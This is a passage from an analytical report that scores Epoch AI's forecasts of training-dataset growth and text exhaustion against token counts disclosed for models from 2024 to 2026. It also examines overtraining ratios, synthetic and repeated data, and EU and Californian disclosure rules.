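| Range from growth interval | 17–27 | 33–81 | 47–158 |
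| Largest text count | 36 | 36 | 38 |
| Largest count of any kind | 40 | 48 | 48 |

With a January start, the projection was close to the dataset sizes disclosed in spring 2025. Qwen3's dataset was 1.1 times the projected size, and Llama 4 Scout's was 1.25 times. The close match depends partly on when the forecast is scored. In March it would have looked too high, and on 1 April 2025 the largest disclosed dataset was still 18 trillion tokens against a projected 30 trillion, a log error of −0.22. Meta and Alibaba released their new models that month, which moved the error for the overall record to +0.10.

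The forecast was about human writing, but Qwen3's total also includes synthetic data, according to the developer's description in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. If more than 4 trillion of its tokens were synthetic, the human-written part was smaller than projected.

By April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 43% of the projected tokens, a log error of −0.37, which put it almost a year behind the projection. Qwen3, which still held the text record, was ten months behind, and MiMo-V2.5 was about six months behind, with a log error of −0.20.

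MiMo-V2.5 also falls inside the range for April 2026, above a slow end of 42 trillion. That result depends on a few days' timing, since ProPakistani (2026) covered Xiaomi's release at the end of the month. If the company had waited until May, the April record would have been Scout's 40 trillion, just below the range. For December, even the slow end from the January start is 62 trillion, well above the largest clear count.

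The central projection for December is 130 trillion tokens, which equals the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues of all the text in Common Crawl before filtering. A developer could reach it only by repeating text, generating synthetic text or collecting a lot of text from outside that archive.

The shortfall is larger when only human text is counted. MAI-Thinking-1, with 30 trillion tokens, most closely matches the kind of dataset the forecast describes, although it includes licensed as well as public writing. For early June 2026, the January line projected 83 trillion tokens and the June line 57 trillion, which gives log errors of −0.44 and −0.28 respectively.

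### The starting date

Moving the start from January to June lowers the line by a factor of about 1.5 on every later date and adds 0.16 to every log error, which is enough to change the conclusion. With the June start, the forecast was too low in April 2025, when both Qwen3 and Scout were above even the fast end of the range. A year later, the line was at 53 trillion. MiMo-V2.5 was just below it, with a log error of −0.04, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was at the slow end of the range.

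The December result also depends on the growth rate. A projection that starts in June and grows at the slowest rate in the interval reaches 47 trillion by December. MiMo-V2.5's 48 trillion is just inside the projected range, and Inkling's 45 trillion would be just outside. The text record of 38 trillion is clearly outside with either starting date. The forecast can therefore be presented as a success by choosing the June start, the slowest rate and the multimodal count, or as a failure by choosing the January start and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

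A start later than January fits the disclosed counts better, because nobody disclosed a dataset of 10 trillion tokens until Databricks released DBRX at the end of March. The January start therefore makes the forecast look somewhat worse in 2026 than it should. The June start has the opposite problem in 2025, because Llama 3 was already well above the line on the day the line began.

Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year from that point gives 37 trillion by the release of Qwen3 about a year later, and Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. This isn't the published projection, but it tests the growth rate on record dataset sizes, which is what Villalobos and colleagues applied it to.

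| From Llama 3 to | Text record, growth in orders of magnitude a year | Record of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| April 2026 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| December 2026 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The projected growth rate was 0.38, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.48. The forecast was almost exactly right for a year, but after that the average observed rate fell below the interval for both kinds of record. Choosing a different starting date would not remove this change, because it would shift all the errors by the same amount. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the projection rose 2.4-fold regardless of the starting date, while the record for all kinds of data rose 1.2-fold and the text record did not rise.

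That is the best evidence that the 2024 curve failed in its second year, and it comes from several developers. DeepSeek, Meituan, Liquid AI, Thinking Machines and Xiaomi all published counts between 32 and 48 trillion tokens in 2026, well below the 77 trillion that the January line had reached by April. The evidence for text is incomplete, because Alibaba held the text record until May 2026 and has not published a comparable count since. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* again lists training data as undisclosed.

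A clear statement from MiniMax could still reverse the result. If the company trained M3 on 100 trillion tokens, the log error in December 2026 would be −0.11 with the January start and +0.05 with the June start.

### Was the curve better than simpler forecasts?

A no-change forecast made in June 2024 would have kept the record at 15 trillion tokens. The next table compares its log errors with those of the two Epoch AI lines. In each cell, the first number is for the text record and the second is for the record of any kind.

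| Forecast | April 2025 | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 line from January | +0.05 / +0.10 | −0.33 / −0.20 | −0.53 / −0.43 |
| 2024 line from June | +0.22 / +0.26 | −0.16 / −0.04 | −0.37 / −0.27 |
| 2022 line | +0.59 / +0.63 | +0.36 / +0.48 | +0.23 / +0.33 |
| No change from 15 trillion | +0.38 / +0.43 | +0.38 / +0.51 | +0.40 / +0.51 |

Until April 2026, the 2024 projection was more accurate than the no-change forecast from either start. By December, the projection for text was less accurate than the no-change forecast from the January start and only slightly more accurate from the June start. So two and a half years after publication, assuming that text datasets would stop growing was about as accurate as extending the historical trend.

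Epoch AI's 2022 line is now the closest of the four for text, but it was far too low for two years and became accurate only when the record stopped rising. Its mean absolute error for text over the three dates is 0.39, compared with 0.30 for the 2024 line from January and 0.25 for the same line from June. An average over three overlapping dates is a rough guide, but the 2024 line was the better one for someone who needed a forecast that year.

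A projection with faster growth would have missed by more. According to Epoch AI's data page, language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Applied to the same 10 trillion tokens, that rate gives 210 trillion by April 2026 with the January start and 120 trillion with the June start. The log errors are −0.64 and −0.40, even with MiMo-V2.5 as the record.

### The compute-based half of the 2024 forecast

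Half the weight in the 2024 forecast went to a second curve, which converts projected training compute into a compute-optimal dataset size. If we approximate the compute projection as fivefold yearly growth, this curve starts near 13 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, reaching about 38 trillion in April 2025 and 84 trillion in April 2026. Its log errors are −0.02 for Qwen3 and −0.24 for MiMo-V2.5, similar to those of the trend line.

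The compute-based curve matched Qwen3's disclosed token count in April 2025 by coincidence. The curve assumes a developer with the world's largest compute budget who follows the Chinchilla rule. Alibaba used less compute and overtrained the model heavily. Epoch AI lists Qwen3's training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the rule gives only 4 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used nine times as many. The disclosed counts are therefore a weak test of the curve, because they come from models that don't fit its assumptions.

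The projection's main input, the size of the largest training run, has had an outside review. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded its own scenario of AI development and judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single run. Its best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, the largest run stayed about the same size for the last ten months of 2025, when fivefold annual growth would have made it 3.8 times as large. The corresponding compute-optimal dataset would be about half the projected size.

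The review seems to conflict with Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth, but both can be correct, because a trend fitted to many frontier models can keep rising for some time while the largest single run doesn't grow. The AI Futures Project also describes its own uncertainty as extremely wide, because companies say so little about their compute. Its guess is a reason to doubt the compute-based curve after early 2025, but it isn't strong enough evidence to conclude that the curve was wrong.

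### The exhaustion dates

The 2022 forecast of when training datasets would reach the stock of high-quality text was accurate, judged only by its date. The median date was mid-2024 on the trend line and early 2024 on the compute-based projection. DBRX's training dataset passed the stock estimate of 11 trillion tokens in late March 2024, about three months before the trend-line median and less than two months after the compute-based one. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, passed the top of the range for the stock, 21 trillion tokens, while still within both 90% intervals for the date.

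The published median date was closer to the actual event than the central growth line, which doesn't reach the stock until August 2025, 17 months after DBRX. That makes the date weaker evidence for the method, because the line was supposed to lead to it.

Databricks had trained DBRX on as many tokens as Epoch AI thought existed in all high-quality text, but this did not exhaust the world's books, papers and good web pages. Within about two years, other developers had raised the record to four times the size of DBRX's dataset. Datasets could grow past the supposed limit because Epoch AI had underestimated how much high-quality text existed.

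In June 2025 the startup Essential AI released Essential-Web, a public dataset of 24 trillion tokens (Import AI, 2025). It was larger than the top of the 2022 range for the entire stock of high-quality text. Some of it would not have met the 2022 standard for high-quality text, but developers' standards had changed by then.

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had already raised their estimate of the stock of usable text in June 2024. The dataset counts support that revision. They also indicate that the 2022 projection underestimated how fast datasets would grow, and correcting that alone would have made the projected exhaustion date earlier. The low stock estimate had the opposite effect and was the larger error.

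The 2024 forecast's main date is still in the future, but its more aggressive variant can now be checked. That variant assumed overtraining at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio and projected that datasets would use up the effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens by 2025. The largest disclosed dataset of that year had 40 trillion tokens, which gives a log error of −0.88, the largest of any projection. Uncertainty about the stock doesn't account for the miss, since the bottom of the 90% interval was 100 trillion.

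Still, the variant applied only if developers overtrained that heavily on the largest compute budgets, which Villalobos and colleagues thought might make commercial sense, depending on demand. Scout was overtrained heavily enough, with about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, some 118 times the Chinchilla ratio, but Meta trained it with only 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on 300 trillion tokens at 100 times the ratio takes roughly 65 times as much compute. The disclosed record is thus evidence that no open developer combined heavy overtraining with a frontier budget in 2025, but it provides little evidence about what would have happened if one had.

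The milder variant, which assumes overtraining at five times the ratio, gives 2027. The record would have to grow more than sixfold from 48 trillion tokens by the end of that year. This is unlikely but still possible, because the record grew faster than that in the nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The main forecast had a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. It gave only about a 10% chance of exhaustion before 2026, so the fact that exhaustion has not happened yet is only weak evidence in its favor. To reach 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2028, the disclosed record would have to grow about 2.4 times a year, the rate Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2024. It has grown more slowly than that since the spring of 2025.

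## Why disclosed datasets left the projected path

In spring 2025 the largest disclosed datasets were about as big as Epoch AI had projected a year earlier, but developers reached that size differently from how the compute-based half of the forecast assumed. They trained fairly small models with modest amounts of compute, using far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Since then, no developer has clearly disclosed a run that combines such a high ratio of text to parameters with much more compute, and the largest disclosed dataset size has barely increased.

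### Compute and tokens per parameter

Let r be the number of training tokens per active parameter, so that r = D/N. Replacing N with D/r in the compute formula, C = 6ND, gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore

D = √(rC/6).

Epoch AI's compute-based curve is this formula with r fixed at 20. Taking logarithms splits any change in the token count into two parts:

change in log D = ½ × change in log C + ½ × change in log r.

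A developer can therefore train on ten times as many tokens by increasing compute a hundredfold, increasing the ratio of tokens to parameters a hundredfold, or combining smaller increases in both. The last column below gives the tokens that each model's compute would support at the Chinchilla ratio.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens reported (trillions) | Tokens at r = 20 (trillions) |
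|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 15.6 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 36 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 33 | 5.7 |

Llama 3.1-405B came closest to the forecast's assumptions, as a very large run with a ratio not far above 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba, by contrast, trained Qwen3 at 82 times the Chinchilla ratio, which made the dataset about nine times as large as the Chinchilla ratio would have given for the same compute. Training on as much text at 20 tokens per parameter would have needed 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

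The next table splits the changes between models, in orders of magnitude. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Change | Tokens | Part from compute | Part from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Chinchilla | +0.67 | +0.14 | +0.53 |
| Chinchilla to Llama 3.1-405B | +1.05 | +0.90 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1-405B to Qwen3-235B | +0.36 | −0.45 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.04 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
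| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.35 | +0.24 | +0.11 |

Between GPT-3 and Qwen3, the token count rose 120-fold, or 2.08 orders of magnitude. The increase in tokens per active parameter contributed 1.49 of these, and the increase in compute contributed 0.59. The trend line in the 2024 forecast was right about the size of datasets in spring 2025, but nearly three quarters of the growth since GPT-3 had come from a ratio that the compute-based curve holds constant.

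This accounting doesn't show what developers were trying to do. Many of them probably choose the dataset first and accept whatever ratio results. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen3 model that Tramel lists, from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion. The ratio therefore runs from about 1,100 to 60,000 within one family, and Alibaba need not have aimed for the highest value.

### The best ratio for mixture-of-experts models

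Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter from dense models, but most of the large models since 2025 are mixtures of experts. If the best ratio for mixtures of experts is much higher, Qwen3 was less overtrained than it looks.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models and fitted

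best D = 22.9 × C^0.456.

For Qwen3's compute, the formula gives about 4.2 trillion tokens, almost the same as the Chinchilla rule. This agreement is weak evidence, because the largest runs used to fit the formula took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Qwen3 took about 16,000 times as much. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives roughly 60 to 70 tokens per active parameter. The ratio falls as compute grows, because in this fit the best model size rises faster than the best dataset size.

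Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a higher range, placing the region near the Chinchilla optimum at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter for a design in which 8 of 512 experts process each token. The company uses this range for experiments and doesn't present it as a fitted optimum. If the range is taken at face value, the optimal amount for Qwen3's compute would be 9 to 13 trillion tokens, so Alibaba still used about three to four times that amount.

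*K2-Horizon* suggests why active parameters alone are a poor guide to how extreme a token-to-parameter ratio is. It compares a dense model of 32 billion parameters with a sparse one with 4.7 billion active parameters, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The dense model saw about 680 tokens per active parameter and the sparse one about 4,700, yet the sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. A new attention design that only the sparse model has may partly explain this result. Still, a ratio of several thousand is clearly less extreme in a mixture of experts than in a dense model.

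Wan and colleagues also warn that 6ND understates the compute of mixture-of-experts models, because it leaves out work that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Much of this work is attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another, and it takes more compute as the text gets longer. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), doubling Kimi K2's attention heads would have raised the compute needed to run it by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. Developers do most pretraining on much shorter stretches of text (8,192 tokens for K2-Horizon), so the error in pretraining compute should be smaller. A 20% error in compute also changes the implied dataset size by only about 10%.

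If frontier developers train sparse models and Microsoft's range applies to them, the compute-based curve should have used a ratio of 100 to 200, which would multiply every projected value by 2.2 to 3.2. Its value for April 2026 would then be 190 to 270 trillion tokens instead of 84 trillion, and the disclosed datasets would be even further below the curve.

### Heavy overtraining on small budgets

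The most aggressive variant of the 2024 forecast projected a dataset of 300 trillion tokens by 2025, which would have required a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Developers trained models at that ratio, but with far less compute.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Projected run's compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
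| Llama 4 Scout | 17 | 2,400 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 15 | 3,200 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 110 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 | 4,700 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 440 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3 | over 6,700 | over 3.6 × 10²³ | up to 750 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 1.5 | 25,000 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 790 |

(NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) gives "over 20T tokens" for that model, hence the inequalities.)

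On Qwen3's compute budget, training on 300 trillion tokens would have limited the model to 2.7 billion active parameters. That is about 111,000 tokens per active parameter, whereas Microsoft AI trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 to keep them compact enough for heavy use. A company with a frontier budget presumably wants the strongest model it can get, and past some point more parameters help more than more text. Llama 3.1-405B, the only disclosed model with close to a frontier budget, was trained on 39 tokens per parameter.

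One example is weak evidence of how companies behave at the frontier. The disclosed models establish only that the publicly observable heavy overtraining used less than a fiftieth of the compute that the variant required.

### Why the record stopped rising

For the record to follow the January 2024 line, a developer had to train a model on about 77 trillion tokens by April 2026. At Qwen3's ratio of tokens to active parameters, that takes 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.6 times Qwen3's compute. Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold per year gives that increase in a little less than a year, so an open developer could have reached the projected size by keeping pace with the frontier and overtraining as heavily as Alibaba did.

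DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the 2026 run that is easiest to compare with Qwen3, used twice Qwen3's compute but less than half as many tokens per active parameter. At Qwen3's ratio, the same compute would have covered 51 trillion tokens. On a logarithmic scale, with Qwen3 as the baseline, about half of V4-Pro's shortfall from the projected dataset size comes from the lower ratio and half from compute that grew more slowly than the projection required.

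#### Larger models

The ratios of training tokens to active parameters support this explanation. The 2026 models with clear counts and more than 20 billion active parameters all have lower ratios than Qwen3: about 870 for MAI-Thinking-1, 710 for GLM-5, 670 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 640 for both MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the largest K2-Horizon model, and 360 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Z.AI kept its ratio almost constant between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, raising active parameters by 25% and tokens by 24%. Moonshot increased model size much more, from 32.6 billion active parameters in K2 to 104.2 billion in Kimi K3. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on no more than the roughly 30 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2.5, K3 would have needed more than three times as much compute as K2.5.

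*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes Moonshot's public case for scaling pretraining. Developers can spend compute before deployment, on bigger models and more data, or afterwards, on longer reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores for its attempts. Moonshot argues that open developers have advanced quickly in the second area but barely at all in pretraining, with most models stuck at around a trillion total parameters. It also argues that if they keep applying better methods to base models of similar size, their results will converge while the gap to the best closed models widens.

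This account is useful because it comes from a company that had just trained the largest open model, though the company had an obvious interest in saying that size matters. But the stagnation it describes is in total parameters, which don't appear in the formula for D. DeepSeek more than doubled its token count between V3 and V4-Pro during that period. The preference for larger models also can't be separated from the supply of text, because a developer that had run out of good text would also put extra compute into parameters.

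#### Reinforcement learning

If companies moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, token counts would have been lower. Kimi K3 had an elaborate second phase of training. Moonshot trained nine teacher models and combined them into one, and it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers for the model to work in, across training and evaluation. Those figures show the scale of the work but can't be converted into a share of the compute budget.

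The K2-Horizon team reported that post-training for its largest model took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. The supervised part used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the 15.1 trillion used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning could account for a larger share of the compute than of the time, because that stage trained several specialists in parallel. Even so, there is little sign in these figures that post-training was large enough to leave pretraining short of compute.

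The Decoder reports that Arcee cut short the fine-tuning of Trinity Large because it had limited time on its cluster. This did not shorten pretraining, which had already finished at 17 trillion tokens. I would not generalize from a startup to DeepSeek or Alibaba, but the published evidence for this explanation is weak.

#### Limited chips

No 2026 model in the table of disclosed counts whose active parameters and tokens are both known took as much compute to train as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B did in 2024. V4-Pro took about a quarter as much.

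Smaller companies say openly that chips constrain them. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) explains that the startup lacks the 100,000 chips of a big laboratory, so it turned to better algorithms. It reports matching DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model with about 50 times less compute. Magic's training compute, around 2 × 10²³ FLOP, is enough for only about 7 trillion tokens, even at Qwen3's ratio of tokens to parameters. Moonshot reports that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The forecasts did not account for such gains, which let developers build better models without larger datasets.

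A chip shortage alone can't explain why the record dataset size stayed flat. With the compute it used for V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5's ratio of tokens to active parameters, DeepSeek could have trained a model with 22 billion active parameters on 72 trillion tokens, which would have set a new record. It trained a larger model on fewer tokens instead.

#### Scarce text and stricter filtering

Moonshot wrote in *Kimi K2* that it was trying to learn more from each token because high-quality human data was becoming harder to find. Microsoft AI published the numbers needed to test such a claim. The table shows them for the main pretraining run of MAI-Thinking-1, in trillions of tokens.

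| Source | Distinct tokens available | Tokens used in training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft had about 29 trillion distinct tokens after filtering and trained on at most 17 trillion of them, leaving at least 12 trillion or so unused. Meanwhile, it trained on its mathematics data five times. The company had enough text overall but too little of the kinds it most wanted, so it repeated code rather than train on the remaining web pages.

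Whether data is scarce depends on the developer's goal. Microsoft chose its mixture to minimize a score in which coding had half the weight, so a company that cared more about other languages would have found plenty of unused material. Microsoft's shortage may also have been worse than most because it had ruled out synthetic text and public datasets.

One of its experiments may help explain why developers don't simply add more of whatever data is available. The team compared two mixtures, one heavy in science and one heavy in code, on held-out science problems. The science-heavy mixture was better for small models, but in models with 23 billion active parameters, trained on about 20 trillion tokens, the code-heavy mixture overtook it midway through the run. The team suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3%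 of the other. Their lack of variety seems to have mattered more as the model grew.

It is unclear whether filtering became stricter after April 2025. Microsoft removes duplicates at several stages and found that this improved its models, but it doesn't compare its filtering with earlier practice. The 2024 forecast already assumed that developers would discard 60% to 90% of deduplicated web text, so strict filtering alone was not a departure from the forecast.

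#### Selective disclosure

Releasing a model's weights reveals its size, but not how much text it was trained on. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes K3's 93 layers and their arrangement from the published configuration, but the configuration does not give a token count. Alibaba has not disclosed a dataset size since Qwen3, so one of its later models could have set a new record.

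Undisclosed datasets may be larger than any disclosed one, but nondisclosure can't explain why growth slowed at companies that kept publishing their dataset sizes. DeepSeek and Z.AI kept publishing, and neither reported a larger dataset than Qwen3's. Of the six explanations, the best supported are that developers built larger models and that open developers' compute grew slowly. A shortage of particular kinds of text is a plausible reason why developers preferred larger models to larger datasets.

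### Synthetic text and repeated passes

When developers wanted more tokens than their best sources could supply, they could easily repeat human text or have a model generate new text. Few have published how much they repeated or generated.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Synthetic or reworded | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 15.6 | none from other models | not published |
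| Phi-4 (2024) | 10 | 55% | not published |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 25 | about 8% from new rewording alone | not published |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 | up to 47% | not published |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 30 | none | at least 44% |
| Soofi S (2026) | 27 | included, no total | about 40% |
| K2-Horizon, four models (2026) | 22 | about 45% | not published |

Some of the percentages are more reliable than others. For Phi-4, Tramel quotes Microsoft's own mixture, which was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages. The 8% for Nemotron 3 Nano assumes that NVIDIA used each of its 2.1 trillion rewritten tokens once, which it produced by applying five prompts to Common Crawl pages. That figure excludes synthetic text from NVIDIA's older collections. The figures for Trinity Large and K2-Horizon also assume that the developers used all the synthetic text they generated once. Most of Arcee's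 synthetic text for Trinity Large, 6.5 trillion tokens, is web material.

Without synthetic or repeated text, the training datasets contain about 9 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, 12 trillion for the K2-Horizon models and at most 17 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. Meta had already used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. By these figures, the amount of distinct human writing in a large training dataset has hardly grown in two years, and repetition and synthetic text account for most or all of the increase in reported counts. The clearest case is MAI-Thinking-1, whose dataset has 14.4 trillion more tokens than Llama 3.1's but includes at least 13 trillion repeated tokens.

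Meta may also have repeated text, in which case Llama 3.1's dataset contained less distinct text than its count suggests, and the amount of distinct text grew more afterwards than the comparison shows. No model with published shares of repeated or synthetic text has held the size record since Llama 3. Repetition and synthetic text can explain how ordinary large datasets kept growing after 2024, but nobody outside the companies that set the records can tell how much they contributed to the largest ones.

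## Datasets whose size is not disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train some of the strongest models on some of the largest budgets, but none of them publishes token counts for its leading models. If any of them has trained on far more than 48 trillion tokens, the largest disclosed count, the December 2026 shortfall against the 2024 forecast is smaller than the disclosed counts suggest, or there is no shortfall. Smaller undisclosed datasets would not change the result.

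### The end of disclosure

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's data sources, the weight of each, and the total number of training tokens. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted all of this, along with the model's size and training compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Google reported in 2022 that PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, but in May 2023 it wrote only that PaLM 2's corpus was significantly larger.

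Later system cards are no more specific. Anthropic described Claude 4's training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party data, user data and text it had generated itself. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the passage at length. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an essay from the European policy group Open Future, found similarly brief descriptions in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

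The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards a company a point for reporting the size of its training data, broken down by text, images and so on, to one significant figure. This rounding changes a number by a factor of 1.5 at most, or less than six months of growth on the 2024 trend line, so the reported figure would be precise enough to score the forecast. Anthropic received a zero on this item, and Stanford CRFM records the reason as the protection of "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

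Transparency as a whole also declined. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41. Some of the drop comes from stricter criteria for several indicators, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size. Without compute and parameter counts, outsiders have little basis for estimating dataset size.

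Open-weight developers have kept publishing dataset sizes while disclosing less about other things. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases from 17 model families on the 24 indicators that concern pretraining. Some of these releases are groups of variants that share a report. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and Islam and Zaman both checked every score against the sources. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first model to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

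Of the 41 entries, 37 met the data-size requirement, including 23 of the 27 that offered open weights without the training data and code. Only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject or type of source, two gave one by language, and two met the requirement for training compute. Readers can therefore usually find out how much text an open developer used, but rarely what it consisted of. They would need to know that to separate distinct human writing from everything else.

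The share of recent models with a published dataset size is probably lower than the 37 in 41 that Islam and Zaman found. They included no closed models and normally required a technical report, which favors well-documented releases. Their Qwen sequence stops at Qwen3, so it excludes the later models whose dataset sizes Alibaba has not disclosed.

### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The template has three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers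 of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal.

OpenAI selected the top size band for text data in its forms for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and again in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). A fivefold increase in its text data over those nine months would not have changed the band it selected.

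Anthropic also chose the top band for Claude Opus 5 (*Public Summary of Training Content*, 2026), as did xAI for Grok 4.5 (*Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, 2026). Google submitted a single form for a family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 3.5 Flash (*Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, 2026). Maynard compared 11 filings in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in the top band. One of the six was for SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained on about 11 trillion tokens.

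The bands therefore can't separate 30 trillion tokens from 150 trillion, because the top one covers everything above 10 trillion. That was already a poor boundary when the Commission published the template, 16 months after Databricks had trained DBRX on 12 trillion. Compared with the January line's 130 trillion for December 2026, a tick in the top band rules out only log errors below −1.11. Two more boundaries, at 50 and 100 trillion, would settle most of the argument about the 2024 forecast.

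Finer bands would not solve the usual counting problems. The form covers all training data, not just pretraining data, and providers may leave out datasets that change continuously. Anthropic's total includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's includes synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some material it collected as late as August 2026, four weeks before release. Neither company states whether it counts repeated passes. OpenAI also applies the quantities in its GPT-6 Astra filing to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it may never report separate sizes for later versions.

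Providers can give more precise figures. Bria, which makes image models, wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" in the text field, the only exact figure Maynard found.

Many models have no summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab also grades the summaries, but a better grade doesn't mean that the dataset's size is known. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for transparency and GPT-6 Astra a C+, although DeepSeek published its model's token counts in a technical report and OpenAI has published none for Astra.

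California's AB 2013, which came into force on 1 January 2026, is potentially more demanding. It requires disclosure of the approximate number of data points in the training datasets, according to a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the data for all of the company's systems together as "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content". That description would fit the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 as well as it would fit 150 trillion, so it is even less useful for estimating dataset size than the European form.

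Companies face little pressure to disclose more. The law sets no specific penalty, as Mondaq notes, and xAI sued to overturn it shortly before it took effect. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects smaller developers to model their documents on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Leaked counts for PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Press reports have given dataset sizes for two important closed models, both from 2023. Each leaked figure differs from the one on Epoch AI's data page mostly because the two are in different units.

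CNBC reported in May 2023, from internal Google documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI lists its dataset at 2.7 trillion, which is 3.6 trillion tokens converted to words at the old ratio of 0.75. The compute entry fits as well, because

6 × 340 × 10⁹ × 3.6 × 10¹² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is the listed value. This agreement doesn't confirm the leak, since the compute entry was probably calculated from it.

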